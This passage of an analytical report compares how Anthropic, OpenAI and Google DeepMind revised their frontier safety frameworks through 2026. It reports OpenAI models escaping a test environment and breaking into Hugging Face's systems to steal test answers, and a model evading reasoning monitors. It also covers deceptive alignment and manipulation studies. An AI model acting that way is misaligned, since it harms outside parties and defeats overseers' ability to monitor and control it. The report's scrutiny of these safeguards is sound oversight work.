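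On the same day, METR released a broader study of the company's progress up to October. METR had seen internal benchmark scores, data on training and forecasts for a future model, and had interviewed staff. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the main result was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase.

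Outsiders could check little of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR also found that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways. Mowshowitz points out that the acceleration is clear only when internal models are included, so anyone looking only at the released models could argue that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed.

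Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version, concluded from the public text that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra noted that Anthropic's staff informally reported working about twelve times as fast with internal models, close to the estimate of ten. But such self-reports are weak evidence, given METR's criticism of the February survey.

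### The determination in the prospectus

The public learned of Anthropic's decision from documents for investors. On 26 October, the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company needs to sell shares to the public. It then revised the paragraph about this risk twice in fifteen days, and Zinner compared the three versions.

In October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred. It also wrote that it "may imminently meet" its policy's definition of dramatic acceleration (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

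On 10 November Anthropic wrote that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on "what we expect from future models", and said that it was not relying on what it had observed from current ones. It also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, Anthropic had written that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

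The two statements are compatible because, since version 3.1, expecting the rate of progress to double has been enough to meet the threshold. That rule is reasonable, since benchmark results appear only after the research that produced them, and a company that waits for them will recognise an acceleration late. But outsiders find a forecast harder to assess than a measurement. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, and its forecasts were among the material it had removed from METR's study.

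Anthropic probably disclosed the news in its prospectus because companies that sell shares to the public in the United States can be liable for leaving important facts out of one. Under its own policy, Anthropic could have waited until its next Risk Report, due by February 2027. Two days after the filing, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

### What followed

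The policy leaves it unclear what the determination triggered. Anthropic can meet the threshold through its general rate of progress, but several of the consequences depend on having a particular model that is "highly capable". For example, outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report is compulsory only if the report covers such a model. If Mythos 5.2 does not qualify, Anthropic may have met the threshold before it had a model covered by that rule. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could request a review anyway, but Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report.

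The competitor clauses may apply sooner, because the clause for a company in the lead also covers a highly capable model that the company "will imminently develop". But that clause applies only if there is clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model too, and Anthropic would have to judge that itself.

In the 10 November filing, Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications and would publish more. Twenty days later, it announced the pause in general releases and the 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. The wait acts directly on the feedback loop that motivated the threshold, but the policy lists neither step among its measures for this level.

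### Repair or retreat

The dates support the suspicion that Anthropic changed its threshold as its models approached it. It removed the lower level two weeks after saying it could barely rule that level out. It then made the remaining threshold harder to meet one week before the date by which METR thought Anthropic's models might have crossed it. The second baseline could matter a great deal because Anthropic was fairly confident that its progress had sped up in 2025 for reasons other than AI, so the threshold might require doubling that faster pace.

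But each change also has a reasonable explanation. Anthropic had been working on version 3.0 for a year, so the February announcement cannot have prompted it. The main requirement attached to the lower level remains in another form, because Risk Reports must discuss the danger of sabotage by misaligned models whether or not a model can do a junior researcher's job. The July revision fixed a real flaw. Anthropic described the case that exposed the flaw and gave the new wording its own section in the August Risk Report.

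The strongest evidence that the rewording was an honest repair is that Anthropic declared the threshold met four months after making it harder to meet. The company could have pointed to the uncertain result for Mythos 5.2 and waited for more data. It also made the declaration while preparing to sell shares, although some investors may have welcomed the news that its models were speeding up its research.

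The changes in wording therefore look mostly like repairs, but Anthropic weakened the consequences of meeting the threshold. Under version 2.2, crossing the upper level would have required safeguards beyond ASL-3, backed by the promise to pause. When Anthropic concluded in November 2026 that the threshold had been met, it had no such obligation. Karnofsky had predicted that the company would find it easier to admit that a model was dangerous once doing so no longer risked triggering a pause, and this is what happened. It is impossible to know whether Anthropic would have reached the same conclusion under the old rule.

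The loss of the lower level also looks more serious in hindsight. Anthropic has admitted that it noticed an earlier acceleration only afterwards, the kind of failure that an earlier threshold might have prevented. Anthropic suggested adding such a threshold in version 3.0 and repeats the suggestion in version 3.4.

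## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: few revisions and disputed applications

OpenAI has seldom changed the text of its Preparedness Framework. It published a beta version in December 2023 and version 2 in April 2025, and had apparently not issued a third by early December 2026. Anthropic, which reworded its threshold for AI research several times before declaring that it had met it, issued six versions of its policy in the twenty months after OpenAI's version 2. In 2026, OpenAI and its critics disagreed about what the unchanged framework required, first over a coding model and then over models that broke into another company's systems.

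### From the beta to version 2

Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI rated each model from low to critical in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It gave each model one rating without safeguards and another with them. It could release a model only if the rating with safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or lower.

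Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has only the High and Critical levels, because the company had not used the lower two in its work.

| Provision | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracked categories | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; autonomy | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Narrower |
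| Releasing a High model | Safeguards must bring the rating down to medium | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Depends on judgement |
| Safeguards against misalignment | Evidence of alignment at Critical | Also at High in cybersecurity, for large-scale internal use | Stricter |
| Developing a Critical model | Safeguards must bring the rating down to high | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard | Depends on judgement |
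| Tests during training | Whenever effective compute more than doubles | When forecasts of severe risk justify them | Looser |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of the evaluations | Outside tests if OpenAI thinks a release warrants them and they are feasible | Looser |
| Weaker safeguards at a rival | No provision | OpenAI may adjust its own | Looser |

OpenAI had a good reason to drop the second rating, which came from rerunning the same tests on the model with its safeguards. A model trained to refuse questions about pathogens will do badly on a test about pathogens, even if a determined user could still get the answers out of it. In version 2, OpenAI promises to assess each safeguard separately, for example by measuring how much effort experts need to defeat it.

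But the new standard is harder to check. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on version 2, called the High standard "super vague" and said nobody could tell how much assurance would be enough. In 2023 Mowshowitz wrote in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that the beta already relied on "honoring its spirit and not gaming the metrics". Version 2 has fewer metrics to game, so it relies even more on good faith.

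OpenAI also raised some thresholds and lowered others. One way for a model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity is to be able to produce zero-day exploits, which are attacks that use flaws unknown to the software's makers. In the beta, the model had to be able to do this for all software projects. Version 2 requires it only for "many hardened real-world critical systems", a lower threshold that makes the rule stricter.

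The Critical level for AI research became harder to reach. In the beta, a model qualified if it could do AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding and confirming a way to double training efficiency. Version 2 requires either a superhuman research agent or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The beta also rated a model as Critical if it could escape or survive on its own. OpenAI moved those abilities to a new list of research categories, which it studies without giving them their own thresholds for halting development.

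### The removal of persuasion

In the beta, a model reached High for persuasion if it was as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent". It reached Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. OpenAI could not release a model at either level unless safeguards lowered its rating.

OpenAI now tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A risk counts as severe if it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria and that many of its problems needed society-wide solutions. In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning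 and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

This reasoning is convincing for ordinary propaganda, because its effects build up slowly and other people can respond to it. It is less convincing for persuasion at the old Critical level, which OpenAI had described as a potential weapon for controlling nation-states. The substitutes also work differently. A ban on political campaigning, for example, restricts customers but does not oblige OpenAI to withhold a model that is too persuasive.

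Google DeepMind later added harmful manipulation to its framework. OpenAI covers the subject in its Frontier Governance Framework, a separate document written to address legal requirements.

### What the change log left out

OpenAI listed twelve changes at the end of version 2, including removing persuasion as a tracked risk category and giving less priority to safety drills, which it had planned to hold at least yearly. But it left out a change to how it tests models.

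In the beta, OpenAI promised to test versions of each model that it had fine-tuned (trained further) for the particular kind of misuse. In version 2, it promises to test a version that rarely refuses requests, with the best available tools, and to adapt the method to the access that attackers are likely to have. It mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what it might do if it planned to release the model's weights. In the change log, OpenAI says, accurately, that it gave "more detail" on its methods, but it does not mention that it turned a general promise to test fine-tuned versions into an example.

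The new rule makes sense for attackers who can only send questions to a model, but it is weaker against thieves, who could fine-tune a stolen model however they liked. OpenAI also did not record in the log that it had dropped its requirement to repeat tests whenever effective compute more than doubled.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

Version 2 allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that adjusting them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

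Anthropic had widened its own escape clause six months earlier. OpenAI's conditions are fairly demanding, particularly the last one, which would prevent two companies from repeatedly undercutting each other's safeguards if both followed it. But the clause depends on OpenAI's assessment of another company's safeguards, which OpenAI may know little about.

A less prominent provision could have a similar effect. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments". If rivals have already made a danger more common, OpenAI's model adds less to it, and the group might accept weaker safeguards. The conditions about notifying the public and keeping safeguards stronger than the rival's do not apply to this judgement.

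### Why OpenAI revised the framework

OpenAI gave four reasons for version 2: more capable models would need safeguards that took planning, frequent releases needed tests that could keep up, the growing number of developers made it important to share its thinking, and the field had gained experience. These reasons are plausible, but OpenAI published no experiment with the new text to show why it had to drop persuasion or test fewer fine-tuned models.

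OpenAI (2025) had already said in a February 2025 report for the Paris AI summit that it was working on a revision. By then Anthropic had published version 2.0 of its policy, and OpenAI acknowledged in footnotes that its paired reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's and that Meta's framework had partly informed its five criteria. The footnotes are direct evidence of imitation, which usually has to be inferred from similar wording. They do not count against OpenAI, because copying a rival's reporting system is a sensible way to learn.

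Commercial pressure is a better explanation for the looser testing rules. The Decoder noted that version 2 came shortly after reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews. Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of preparedness, said automation had helped it strike "a good balance". Automated tests save time, and OpenAI wrote that it was releasing better models more often than ever.

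It is harder to show that the new standard for safeguards allowed a release that the beta would have blocked. Three months after adopting it, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, its first system with High biological capability. The beta would have required that system's rating with safeguards to fall to medium, but a model trained to refuse dangerous questions might easily have met that requirement. The new rules also added requirements for OpenAI to write a report on its safeguards and to protect itself against its own models that reach the High level in cybersecurity.

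### Whether version 2 is still in force

Version 2 still appears to be in force. When OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that a new model had reached the Critical level, it used the definition from version 2 and linked the framework's name to the April 2025 update (*Path to Astra*). Two weeks earlier it had promised to "evolve" the framework, so a successor is probably coming. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, describes its safeguards from research to release but does not seem to be a new version of the framework.

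OpenAI also promised in version 2 to review the framework at least once a year. The review need not lead to a new version, and the framework does not require OpenAI to publish the result.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the meaning of "in conjunction with"

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), chief executive Sam Altman called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity".

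The rating was a precaution. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the level, but could not rule it out, because the model was the first to pass the thresholds on all three of the company's cybersecurity tests. One test requires the model to carry out attacks on simulated networks from beginning to end. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios, and its predecessor in 8.

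Under version 2, a High rating in cybersecurity brings several requirements, including safeguards against misalignment (the model acting on its own against its developers' wishes) before large-scale internal deployment. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards, and so of breaking California's new law, which requires companies to follow their published frameworks.

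OpenAI replied that the requirement did not apply. It wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" that its framework was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model combined High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It did not believe that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that OpenAI had neither admitted to departing from its plan nor updated it before the release, and said that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

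The framework offers some support for OpenAI's reading. In the risk column of its table of thresholds, OpenAI wrote that a model could get around its controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. If the danger requires both abilities, a safeguard against it seems unnecessary for a model that has only one. But the table's column for required safeguards does not include this condition.

An appendix to the framework weakens OpenAI's position. It lists five kinds of argument that OpenAI can use to show that it has dealt with misalignment. One is that the model cannot act autonomously, which OpenAI is supposed to support with evaluations of long-range autonomy. Under the framework, then, a lack of autonomy is something for OpenAI to demonstrate, whereas OpenAI interprets it as removing the requirement.

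OpenAI would have had trouble demonstrating it. It admitted in the system card that it had no robust evaluations for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes and its own experts' judgement. The American government's testing centre had seen the model produce new results after tens of hours of analysis. OpenAI could not have pointed to its monitoring of internal use either, because it reviewed the model's actions only afterwards and conceded that this would not be adequate for a report on internal safeguards.

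OpenAI also treated uncertainty about two capabilities differently. It assumed that the model had High cybersecurity capability because it could not rule this out, and it added protection against misuse by customers. But it assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy, which it could not properly measure either. This assumption spared OpenAI restrictions on its own use of the model.

None of this proves bad faith, since a company may not notice that a table is unclear until the wording first matters for a model. But the Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI could have amended the table before the release. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law, and California's attorney general would not say whether there was an investigation.

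### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July raised the question of autonomy again. During an OpenAI cybersecurity test, two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, escaped the test environment. They reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the test answers.

Several safety experts thought the models had reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. In Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026), Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, agreed but thought the classification could be disputed, because the definition mentions zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" and the models might not have used the most serious kind.

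That doubt affects only one of the two ways to reach the level. A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. The classification would then depend on whether the attack was new enough and Hugging Face was well enough protected, and the framework defines neither term.

OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models were Critical. It later wrote that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High, but gave no separate rating for the unreleased model. Johnston also argued that models able to work independently for days, as these had, clearly had long-range autonomy. If so, the framework as OpenAI interpreted it would have required safeguards against misalignment, at least if OpenAI was using the models internally on a large scale.

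### Astra and the Critical level

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, a forthcoming model that had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. Under version 2, OpenAI had to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security standards for that level. It had published examples of safeguards for the High level but none for Critical. It had also written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but had not done so.

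OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. It had separately stopped some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. Its largest planned training run remained on hold, while smaller runs continued under stricter controls.

Whether this satisfied the framework depends on what "specified" means. OpenAI could argue that it had set new security requirements and was allowing only work that met them. A stricter reader could reply that OpenAI was still developing those requirements while some training continued, and that it had not published a Critical standard for outsiders to compare them with. The halt also formally applies to a model that has reached the Critical level, and in August OpenAI had said only that it could not rule this out.

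However, the measures required substantial resources, which makes it unlikely that OpenAI kept its framework only for show. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring that uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. Otherwise, they are expected to pause the activity.

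OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. Its detailed evidence for the rating included expert-led tests in which Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system using flaws it had found itself.

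The safeguards had improved too. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did. OpenAI initially gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions, and admitted that this would also prevent some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

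OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. On the same day it disclosed a weakness in one of the protections, monitors that read the reasoning a model writes out as it works. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling this text and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI regards monitoring as a second layer of defence behind training the model to behave well, but monitoring matters most when that training has failed.

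### What a count of versions misses

Between January and November 2026, Anthropic issued five new versions of its policy and OpenAI apparently issued none. This count overstates the stability of OpenAI's commitments. OpenAI narrowed one requirement through a note in a system card, and it worked out what the Critical level required in a series of posts while developing the first model to reach that level.

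Like the footnote about insiders that Anthropic changed in version 2.2, OpenAI's note about long-range autonomy narrowed a requirement just as a model was about to trigger it. Only Anthropic's change appears in lists of revisions, because Anthropic gave it a version number.

A company can also change who carries out its policy without changing the text. In the beta, OpenAI (2023) assigned a dedicated Preparedness team to run the tests and report every month. Version 2 mentions neither the team nor the monthly reports, so OpenAI could disband the team without amending the framework. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded it in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

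The unchanged text still had advantages. Calvin and Johnston could quote it against the company, and OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the Critical level without first making that level harder to reach. A fair comparison of companies would have to count published interpretations and exceptions as well as new versions, and record whether each came before or after the model it affected. OpenAI has said that it will make its reading of the autonomy condition explicit in a future version. The change log will then date the change to that version, although OpenAI has applied this reading since February 2026.

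## Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework: regular expansion

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has issued new versions of its framework at fairly regular intervals, whereas OpenAI has kept one text since April 2025 and argued about its meaning. Google DeepMind lists four versions, released 263, 230 and 207 days apart. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, version 3.1 was still the newest in late September 2026. Google was still using the tiers introduced in version 3.1 the following month.

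| Version | Date | Main additions | Removed or merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | Critical Capability Levels for autonomy, biology, cyberattacks and AI research | – |
| 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons; deceptive alignment; recommended security levels | Self-copying; help for expert biologists; fixed testing intervals |
| 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | Harmful manipulation; review of large internal deployments | Automated cyberattacks on weakly defended targets; wording about putting work on hold |
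| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Tracked Capability Levels; a higher security standard; governance section; glossary | Misalignment merged with AI research; second misalignment level |

Each of these versions defines seven capability levels. Google has described the changes mostly as additions, but it has dropped about as many levels as it has added. Version 1.0 (Google DeepMind, 2024) included a level for a model that could rent hardware and run copies of itself, and another for a model that could help expert biologists develop new threats. Google removed both in version 2.0 (Google DeepMind, 2025) and did not mention the removals in its announcement, *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025).

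Anthropic had downgraded its threshold for self-copying in October 2024, and OpenAI did much the same in April 2025. The three companies may have imitated one another, or each may have decided separately that self-copying was not dangerous enough to need its own threshold.

### Version 2.0 and the Seoul deadline

Google published version 2.0 six days before the deadline set in Seoul and cited the Seoul commitments in its announcement. The deadline may explain the timing, but it does not explain why version 2.0 added misaligned AI and chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google had already named all of these as candidates for later versions when it published version 1.0, four days before the Seoul pledge.

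Google used the term "deceptive alignment" for the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control, and it set two levels for this risk. A model reaches the first level if it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out such behaviour. As a safeguard, Google proposed an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. A model reaches the second level when that monitor is no longer enough. Google had only research plans for the second level.

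Version 2.0 also recommended how securely to protect a model's weights at each misuse level, using RAND's scale. Google recommended Security Level 2 for weapons and cyberattacks, Level 3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and Level 4 for models that automate it. Anthropic refers to the same scale, which suggests that the companies are drawing on a shared professional standard more than imitating each other.

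### What Google promises and what it recommends

Google's firmest promises are about procedure. In the current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind says it will assess each new frontier model before its first outside release, except for low-risk releases such as one to a few trusted testers. If the model has reached a critical level, the company must also write a safety case that explains why the remaining risk is acceptable and that others can assess. An internal body must accept the safety case before the release.

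The security levels are only recommendations, addressed to the whole field. Google says they will be effective only if every frontier developer applies them. Google can go ahead with less security than it recommends if its protection matches what other developers give to similar models.

If a Google model reaches the critical level for cyberattacks and its weights are less secure than the framework recommends, Google could still continue as long as its closest rival's security is no better. Unlike OpenAI under its competitor clause, Google would not have to announce this or keep its protection stronger than the rival's.

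Since version 3.0, Google has applied similar reasoning to the safeguards on released models. If other public models are just as capable and have few safeguards, Google may treat its own release as adding little risk. OpenAI had added a similar consideration to its framework five months earlier, so Google may have borrowed the idea.

Google argued in February 2025 that security is a collective-action problem, a year before Anthropic used the same argument to justify moving its most demanding security measures into recommendations for the industry. Google had fewer commitments to withdraw because it had never promised to adopt such measures alone.

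Google's promise to pause weakened gradually. In version 1.0, Google wrote that if safeguards were not ready it "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or take other steps such as running more precise tests. In version 2.0, its response "may involve" putting work on hold. Version 3.0, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), omits that wording. Google still rules out releasing a model if the risk is unacceptable, but for misuse risks, further development depends only on security, which Google can judge adequate by comparison with other companies. Google did not mention the change in its announcements, whereas Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in a single revision and defended the decision at length.

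Some wording has become firmer. Version 3.0 introduced its conditions for accepting a risk with "for example", and version 3.1 deleted those words. Google has also been more cautious than the framework requires. On 30 September 2026, it withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The framework treats the scale of a release as one factor in its risk, but does not require restricted access at any level.

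### Harmful manipulation

Google added harmful manipulation to the risks its framework covers five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, so it was not following OpenAI. A model reaches the critical level if people could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, causing additional harm on a severe scale. Google labels this level exploratory.

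*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) says that the addition put into practice Google's research on how generative AI manipulates people. That earlier work had classified manipulative techniques and the harms they might cause. The main measurements came after the new version of the framework.

The first appeared in November 2025 in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The researchers recruited 610 people online. Some talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them of a particular position, which could use manipulative techniques. The others read flashcards with common arguments about the topic. The researchers compared people's opinions before and after, and recorded whether they would donate to a related cause or sign a petition. On most measures, Gemini 3 Pro influenced people more than the flashcards did. It used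 manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was not significantly more effective.

In March 2026, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) described nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The models were least effective on health, where the researchers tested whether the models could change which dietary supplements people preferred. Success in one domain did not predict success in another.

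The effect can be considerable. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the largest odds ratio for changing beliefs was 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. If flashcards changed the minds of 20 people in 100, a ratio of 3.6 would mean that the chatbot changed the minds of about 47.

These experiments show that a chatbot told to manipulate people can outperform printed arguments, but not that it could cause severe harm, which would probably require lasting effects on many people outside a study. OpenAI could cite the same results to defend its decision. Google's reason for adding the level was therefore not that an experiment had revealed a severe danger. But the level gave the company a reason to develop tests, and it has published the materials so that others can repeat the tests. In Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), the main assessment of manipulation takes up about five times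 as many pages as the one for cyberattacks.

Google DeepMind may have added harmful manipulation more because of legal duty than because of research. The European Union's code of practice, which Google signed in the summer of 2025, lists it among the risks companies must assess. Version 3.0 also uses the code's term "systemic risk" in its passage on updates. By April 2026, xAI was testing for harmful manipulation too, and OpenAI covers it in its Frontier Governance Framework.

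### The Deep Think dispute

Under version 3.0, Google had to repeat its risk assessment if a new version of a model had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, it updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini spends more computing power on hard problems. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google published no new safety results with the update.

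The Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations. As Gallagher recounts, a spokesperson first replied that Deep Think was running on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later said that Google had run further evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. In its announcement, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, Google called the model "the upgraded core intelligence" behind Deep Think's results. Google's first reply therefore seems to have been wrong. The Midas Project concluded that people had apparently been using an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to the evaluation of the model's predecessor.

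Before Google said that a new model was behind Deep Think, Noam Brown of OpenAI argued that critics of the release were focusing on the wrong problem. Anyone willing to pay for enough computing power, he said, could already get more out of existing models than Deep Think offered, so companies should test what a model can do with, say, $1,000 of computing. Mowshowitz replied in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that making such performance easy to obtain also helps attackers. Brown's argument is a good reason to change how companies test their models, but Google's statement makes it a weaker defence of this release.

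Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a full evaluation that focused on Deep Think and found that the model had reached no critical level. Deep Think was considerably worse than the ordinary mode at cyberattack tasks once the testers allowed for computing costs. However, the model almost always passed three tests of situational awareness that no earlier model had passed consistently.

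Version 3.0 required Google to assess the model, but not to publish the assessment on the day of release. If the testers finished before 12 February, Google followed this rule but explained itself badly. Otherwise, it broke the rule. The model card gives no date for the tests. Google's statement that it had run further evaluations supports the view that it followed the rule. But Mowshowitz reports that Google also denied that the framework required these evaluations, and that denial is hard to reconcile with such a large gain in performance.

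Google had faced a similar complaint before. In spring 2025, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. It told Fortune (2025) that it had tested the model before release and that a report was coming. Sixty British lawmakers later accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

Two months after the Deep Think dispute, Google narrowed its rule for reassessing improved models. Under version 3.1, an improved model needs a full reassessment only if Google also believes that the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Version 3.0 had given this possibility as the reason for reassessing improved models, and version 3.1 made it a second condition. The change is defensible, because a model that has only become better at translation does not need a new test for biological weapons. It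 would also have made Google's position on Deep Think much easier to defend. In the change log, Google wrote only that it had "included more detail" on its risk management process.

### Why Google issued versions 3.0 and 3.1

Google said version 3.0 drew on lessons from using the earlier versions, work with outside experts and evolving best practice. The European code had appeared in the preceding months. In the same period, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for weapons of mass destruction in testing, an early warning set just below the critical level. Google could not at first rule out that the model had also reached the critical level, but later concluded that it had not.

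Version 3.0 then changed the definition of the level from a substantial increase in a poorly resourced actor's ability to cause mass casualties to the additional harm expected in particular scenarios. Two months later, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold, although it did better than Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on one set of biology tests and about the same on another.

Google said the new definition was better calibrated to real-world harm. That is plausible, since answering questions about biology is much easier than making a weapon. But Google did not report how Gemini 2.5 Deep Think would have scored under the new definition, so outsiders cannot separate the effect of the wording from that of the model. Google kept its safeguards in place as a precaution, so the change made little practical difference at first, though it may have delayed the point at which a model would need a safety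 case.

The same revision made other rules stricter. Besides adding manipulation, Google extended safety-case reviews to large internal deployments of models that reach its critical levels for AI research. But it removed the numerical example from the lower of these two levels. Version 2.0 gave the example of a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress, while version 3.0 requires only that progress be "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The new wording avoids the need to define a doubling, a definition Anthropic has repeatedly amended, but it is much harder for outsiders to check.

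Google said version 3.1 was meant to identify less extreme risks sooner. Its Tracked Capability Levels cover harm that is "significant but not severe". One concerns weapons of mass destruction and partly fills the gap that version 3.0 may have opened below the critical level. The other repeats the first misalignment level almost word for word. Google no longer calls that level critical, but models that reach it now require periodic risk assessments. The old level was only illustrative. Google also removed the second misalignment level, which covered models that monitoring cannot reliably catch.

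Google also raised its recommended security for weapons, cyberattack and manipulation risks to "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. Possible measures include background checks and a 24-hour incident response team. Anthropic had moved in the opposite direction eleven months earlier, when it excluded more insiders from the threats its own standard covers.

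*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a member of GovAI, welcomed the tracked levels and the stronger security. It also pointed out that the tracked and critical levels for weapons differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", which Google does not explain. Google published no test results to justify the changes and announced them only in a short note added to the post about version 3.0. Learning may explain version 3.1, but there is too little evidence to establish that.

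The new governance section is one paragraph long. Google writes that it has clearly assigned responsibilities, but does not say who holds them or who can block a release. In version 2.0, Google named three councils that might approve its response to a warning and assigned one of them to review how the framework was working, but it names no councils in version 3.1. In August 2026, *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reported that 90 specialists who assess Gemini's risks would move from DeepMind to Google's public policy unit in September. Google could move them without amending the framework because it does not specify where they work.

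## How laws changed the frameworks: California, New York and the European Union

No American law required Google to explain why it dropped its wording about putting work on hold on 22 September 2025. A week later California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which requires the largest AI developers to give reasons for any important revision of their frameworks. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and the European Union has its own rules. Anthropic and OpenAI each responded by writing a second document for regulators and keeping the original as a voluntary policy. They can therefore still change some of their most demanding promises without having to explain why to a regulator.

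### What California requires

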